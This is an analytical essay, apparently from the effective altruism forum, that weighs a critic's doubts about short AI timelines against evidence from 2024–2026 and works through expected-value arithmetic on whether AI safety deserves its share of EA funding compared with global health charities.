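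In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and admitted several errors. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had found moved one forecaster's median date for the superhuman coder, under the time-horizon method, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters maintained that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone, because people can't avoid acting on some view of timelines. For example, someone who goes to law school and ignores AGI is implicitly betting that it won't arrive soon enough to make the degree worthless.

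A shift of more than two years shows how fragile the original date was, which supports JWS. But the AI Futures Project also gives an example of a correction that shortens timelines. Davidson's model apparently contained badly wrong parameters, and correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. A model's fragility is therefore a poor reason to expect long timelines. JWS's historical examples also show the danger of trusting a model too much, rather than of building one. Even the corrected 30% would be high enough to matter to someone choosing a career.

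### What has happened since

JWS expected events to settle the most extreme claims within a few years. Events have settled some of them, but the claims that scaling alone is insufficient, that progress would plateau and that AGI isn't near have fared very differently from one another.

Chollet has a good case on the first point. Making the language models of 2024 larger never solved ARC. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC tasks, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make the model reason at length before answering. But this also counts against JWS, who had expected finding the missing pieces to be much harder than scaling up. OpenAI added an important one to a language model within six months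 of JWS's essay.

JWS had said that a solution to ARC would definitely change their opinions, though the direction would depend on how it was solved. The o3 runs didn't comply with the official contest's limits on computing power and internet access, so a strict reader could say the condition wasn't met. Chollet's team has also kept making harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and early reasoning models scored only a few percent on it, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unexplained rules, followed in March 2026, and leading models scored below 1% at launch. These low starting scores support Chollet's view that skill on familiar tasks doesn't carry over easily to new ones. But models overcame the first two tests quickly, so it is risky to treat the third as a lasting barrier. Chollet said in 2025 that he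 had shortened his AGI timeline from about ten years to about five.

The plateau didn't happen. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the longest time horizons METR had found by year:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 (by May) | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

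JWS was right to call METR's early data thin. According to *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026), the first hint that progress had sped up came from only six data points. With more data, the time horizons of recent models were found to double about every 3.5 months, instead of the original seven. So the simple extrapolation that JWS distrusted turned out to be too slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

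That left room to argue that the older method, training models to predict ever more text, had stalled and that gains from reasoning had hidden the stall. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from November 2026, makes that argument hard to maintain. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Using OpenAI's published figures, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from one company's models predicting that company's own code, but they suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up.

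Whether AGI is near is less clear, partly because JWS never gave a date. In June 2024 they predicted that systems made up mainly of a language model would serve as tools for scientists, while new problems would remain difficult. The prediction about new problems was wrong in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization tasks, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Chollet had told Patel he would want to see models do something truly novel that wasn't in their training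 data, and it's hard to think of clearer examples than these proofs.

JWS also predicted that these systems wouldn't exponentially speed up AI research, and here the evidence is more favorable. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from 2026 in which agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

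AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around two and four times, though these figures come with strong caveats in the original reports. Aschenbrenner's automated researcher may therefore arrive later than 2027 but still soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, so people can take AI risk very seriously and still reject the shortest timelines.

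Using an analogy to approaching aliens, JWS told Byrnes that AI would become a primary concern if AGI were visibly on its way. Evidence since 2024 makes that much more plausible, though the arrival date is still unknown. JWS also thought safety research would be hard to justify because AGI would be unlike anything researchers could study. But if AGI develops from language models that can reason and carry out long tasks, researchers can already run experiments on its predecessors, and tractability becomes a reason to do safety research.

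## Does AI safety deserve its share of EA's money and influence?

On 25 October 2023 JWS asked whether most or all longtermist spending was unjustified. GiveWell estimated that saving a life costs about $5,000, but JWS could not find a robust comparable figure from a longtermist organization. The posts JWS found assumed a cut in existential risk of 1% or so, then calculated how much good it would do. They offered very little evidence that any real project was likely to achieve such a cut.

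JWS thought this presented longtermists with a dilemma. If they take expected value calculations literally, they should be able to produce them for their own grants. If they treat the calculations as a rough guide, they can no longer claim that the long-term future overwhelms everything else, and JWS thought EA should then value many different ways of doing good. This second argument is weaker than the first, because a donor who distrusts exact figures can still judge that one cause is the best use of their money. A day later, JWS added a note saying that the post read as more combative than they had intended, and that they had been having a "crisis of faith" and looking for reassurance.

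### The price of a microdoom

Another user, Larks, replied within hours with some rough arithmetic. It uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Larks took the inputs from a critic of longtermism, the philosopher David Thorstad. Humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century for two centuries, and 0.1% per century after that. The population stays at 8 billion and everyone lives to 100, so each century contains 8 billion lives. The calculation then runs as follows:

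- Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth as much as 16 extra centuries of human life, or 16 × 8 billion = 128 billion lives.
- Two percentage points are 20,000 microdooms, so each microdoom is worth 128 billion ÷ 20,000 = 6.4 million lives.
- GiveWell's charities would need 6.4 million × $5,000 = $32 billion to save that many people.

Larks thought that longtermists could buy microdooms for less than $32 billion each. That target is very easy to meet, since at that price, lowering the risk by one percentage point would cost $320 trillion, about three times the world's annual economic output.

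JWS couldn't find these calculations in Thorstad's work, and Larks pointed them to a table in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022). The table gives 16 centuries, but the text next to it gives 160 for the same case, as does the later journal version, *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad's own formula gives 16, so Larks used the right number.

### Why a high risk can favor the present

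Thorstad's paper is an odd source for Larks to rely on, since it argues that a high risk of extinction usually makes reducing that risk less valuable. The argument starts from a simple model. Every century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. Surviving the present century secures that century, worth v, and the chance of a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r after it. Together these come to v ÷ r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

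(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and even removing the danger completely for a hundred years is worth only one century. Pessimism about the risk lowers the value of each percentage point removed, because the survivors face the same high risk in every later century. Thorstad shows that lasting effects don't easily solve this problem either. At 20% risk, an action that cuts the danger by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of one century.

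Putting Larks's population and GiveWell's price into this model gives a rough comparison. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million lives, or 40,000 per microdoom, so the break-even price falls from $32 billion to about $200 million. The whole difference comes from the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Larks's inputs include it and the simple model doesn't. The table converts Thorstad's formula into break-even prices per microdoom, keeping the 20% starting risk and the 10% cut:

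| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0.01% | $320 billion | $54 billion | $0.2 billion |

*High risk, low reward* explains the pattern with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, spending heavily on survival makes sense. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

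Thorstad doubts that the period of high existential risk will be short. People think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall anyway. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how it could become wise enough to make the risk many times smaller. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued using an economic model, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are not the main concern.

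JWS argued from models of this kind that a high risk of extinction works like a discount rate on the future, so the best way to do good is to improve the present. They compared humanity to a patient with terminal cancer, who may gain more from morphine than from a risky treatment that might not work. JWS concluded that people who think AI will probably kill everyone, and that little can be done about it, should earn money for global health charities. They also asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic AI safety organizations, should become a global health charity. Another user, nevakanezzar, had the opposite intuition, that if doom is coming tomorrow, all of today's effort should go into preventing it.

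Who is right depends on how long the danger lasts. The cancer patient resembles the person in danger all year, but many people who fear AI think humanity is in the weekend case, because they expect an AI that shares human goals to protect humanity from most other risks, ending the perils soon after it arrives. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote as too large for the paper, so the paper omits the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI safety. If the perils last for only one century, a microdoom is worth the same under the formula whether p(doom) is 5% or 90%. Pessimism is then a reason to favor bednets only if it also makes microdooms harder to buy. JWS did specify a risk that was both high and intractable, but the argument depends mostly on the intractability.

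In a 2025 comment on Thorstad, JWS recognized aligned superintelligence as one of the main reasons to expect the time of perils to end. They asked why people who are pessimistic about alignment don't leave technical safety research and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. But a pessimist can consistently believe both that alignment will probably fail and that success would make the future safe. JWS also wondered whether longtermists had adopted the time of perils hypothesis to justify work they already favored. That suspicion is harder to answer because nobody can observe the level of risk after an event that hasn't happened.

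### Where are the calculations?

JWS had two replies to Larks. They asked how anyone could know that the calculation's conditions hold. Their example was a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that responsible scaling policies could reduce AI risk tenfold. Under these policies, AI companies commit to safety measures as their models become more capable. JWS asked how Christiano knew this, and whether the reduction would last for a decade, a century or forever.

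JWS also wanted to see longtermist organizations' own calculations, including how much risk they expected after the time of perils and whether they assumed that the population would grow or that humanity would colonize the galaxy. JWS asked, too, how these organizations found out when they were wrong. JWS feared that without answers, longtermist EA would look like any other charity that funds whatever it vaguely thinks is good, when EA's original purpose was to fund what is known to work.

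Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* partly answers this by extending Thorstad's model with more realistic patterns of risk, effects that last for different lengths of time, and new forms of growth. The extended model helps show when reducing existential risk should be a global priority. But a donor also needs to know how much risk a given sum of money removes, which a better model of the future can't provide.

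Michael St Jules's estimate that a career averts at most about 50 microdooms comes closer. Even if only people alive today count, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost $40 million, so matching 50 microdooms would cost $2 billion. If a career in AI safety costs donors $5 million, St Jules's figure could be 400 times too high and the career would still do as much good as spending that money on bednets.

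In this rough comparison, AI safety doesn't need the time of perils, or any longtermist assumption, to compete with bednets, which weakens JWS's argument. But the comparison also strengthens the argument, because AI safety's advantage depends on an input that nobody has measured and that could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 400. The input could even have the wrong sign. In November 2023 titotal pointed out that someone worried about existential risk had started OpenAI, which then set off a race to build more powerful AI.

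In a footnote to the first reply, JWS allowed that work on existential risk might also be justified because it prevents lesser catastrophes. Supporters of that work could then point to benefits within a few decades.

### Deference and the Bay Area

After the London conference of June 2024, JWS reported a lot of discomfort among attendees about funds for building the EA community going to longtermism, and to AI safety in particular. JWS wasn't sure what the truth was and planned to look into it, but felt that the part of EA devoted to AI and the far future had lost the "mandate of heaven" while still controlling much of the community's money and power.

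The phrase comes from Chinese political thought, in which heaven grants a virtuous ruler the right to rule, and rebels justify themselves by claiming that the ruler has lost it. When the user harfe asked what this had to do with AI safety, JWS replied that EA's leaders had come to agree on AI's importance and many ordinary members had deferred to them. JWS didn't accuse the leaders of hiding their real views from the start. JWS wanted the AI safety part of EA to have less influence, and members to stop deferring, especially on AI. JWS also linked EA's recent scandals to its turn towards AI, without explaining how. The link is plausible for the crisis at OpenAI, but much less so for the fraud at FTX.

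One reply was a clear case of the deference JWS objected to. Phib wrote that they didn't know how to judge arguments about explosive AI progress without relying on people who knew more. Phib trusted those people because they had seen the early part of the predicted trends come true. A reader who did the same would have done better on the speed of AI progress after 2024 than one who shared JWS's doubts about scaling. But JWS also objected to deference about how to spend money, and being right about the speed of AI progress doesn't make someone right about that.

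JWS associated the dominant faction with the San Francisco Bay Area, where people seemed to think AI was "the only game in town". JWS's evidence from London was thin. JWS had warned of selection effects, and Joseph Miller's opposite impression of the same event confirms the problem. Lorenzo Buonanno posted figures from the conference app showing that 608 attendees came from the United Kingdom and 196, or 14%, from all of the United States. NickLaing called London the most near-term focused of the EA Global conferences. An opinion common in London may therefore be rare in San Francisco. This fits JWS's picture of a divided movement but doesn't show which side most effective altruists are on.

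JWS also found it odd that LessOnline, a Bay Area conference, was held on the same weekend, and saw this as a sign that the Bay had little interest in the rest of EA. Oliver Habryka, one of its organizers, called the clash about 90% coincidence, because two other events at his venue had fixed the date. He guessed that only 30 to 40 people had faced a real choice between the conferences. But he said he would have hesitated more if he had been keener to invest in EA. JWS was probably right about Habryka's attitude, even though it probably wasn't the main reason for the clash.

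At the conference JWS had asked how members could push back, and got no clear answer. Sarah Cheng thought that discussing things on the Forum was a reasonable way to press for change. The limits of such pressure had come up in November 2023, when JWS urged Open Philanthropy to prepare for hostile coverage. Mohammad Ismam Huda wanted it to answer its critics by becoming more transparent, lobbying less and relying less on billionaires. MvK replied that Open Philanthropy exists to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so it can hardly diversify its donors. JWS's phrase "the community's money" hides this difficulty. Effective altruists can try to persuade the couple, but have no right to vote on their grants. (JWS did favor experiments with more democratic decisions in EA, starting small.)

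### What would justify a smaller share?

JWS gave no figure for AI's share of EA spending, and a figure alone wouldn't settle whether the share is too large, because that depends on what the next dollar achieves in each cause. Ben Millwood's objection about neglectedness, which JWS accepted, rested on the same point. Millwood added that far fewer people worked full-time on making AI safe than on making it more powerful. Chris Leong granted that technical safety research had become much less neglected, but thought governance work was still extremely neglected while governments were making critical decisions.

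JWS had made a very similar point in May 2023, after the previous London conference, writing that the most impactful opportunities were probably in AI governance because the political window was open and might close. This is consistent with their later view that AI safety as a whole takes up too much of EA. But it is a reason to ask which AI projects deserve money, since an argument against one kind of technical research may not apply to a proposal to train government officials.

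By 2025 JWS was specifically criticizing 80,000 Hours' shift toward AI. If longtermist philosophy was behind the shift, they wrote, the organization should publish its model, including how long it expects the time of perils to last, how much its work lowers the risk, and the evidence for both. They were disturbed that leaders of EA organizations might hold longtermist commitments without saying so publicly. The request is reasonable, because the career advice affects people who may not share the philosophy. But an organization could also focus on AI because it expects danger within its readers' lifetimes. The length of the time of perils would then hardly matter, and the organization would instead need to publish its estimate of how much one more person's career lowers the risk.

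Belief in short timelines has also encouraged a more sweeping argument, that AI makes work on other causes useless. If AI goes well, the argument goes, it will cure malaria and end factory farming by itself, and if it goes badly, everyone will be dead. Even if the outcome is somewhere in between, the world may change so much that today's plans become worthless, so it would be better to save resources and wait.

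Each part of this argument overreaches. Even if a superintelligence eliminates malaria in five years, children will die of it before then. New technology also doesn't spread by itself. Effective HIV drugs exist, for example, but the history of HIV treatment shows that access to them depends on governments being willing to pay. Factory farming may be an even harder problem, because an AI that follows most people's present preferences could make it cheaper and expand it. A 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance that other work keeps its value. And if the future is too unpredictable to plan for now, that is also a problem for plans to make AI safe.

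These replies defend other causes against the charge that they are useless, but JWS needs to show more than that, because a useful cause can still be worth less than AI safety. Bednets keep most of their value under short AI timelines, since a net wears out within a few years anyway. But even counting only people alive today, AI safety does more good than bednets if $5,000 spent on it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 8 billion.
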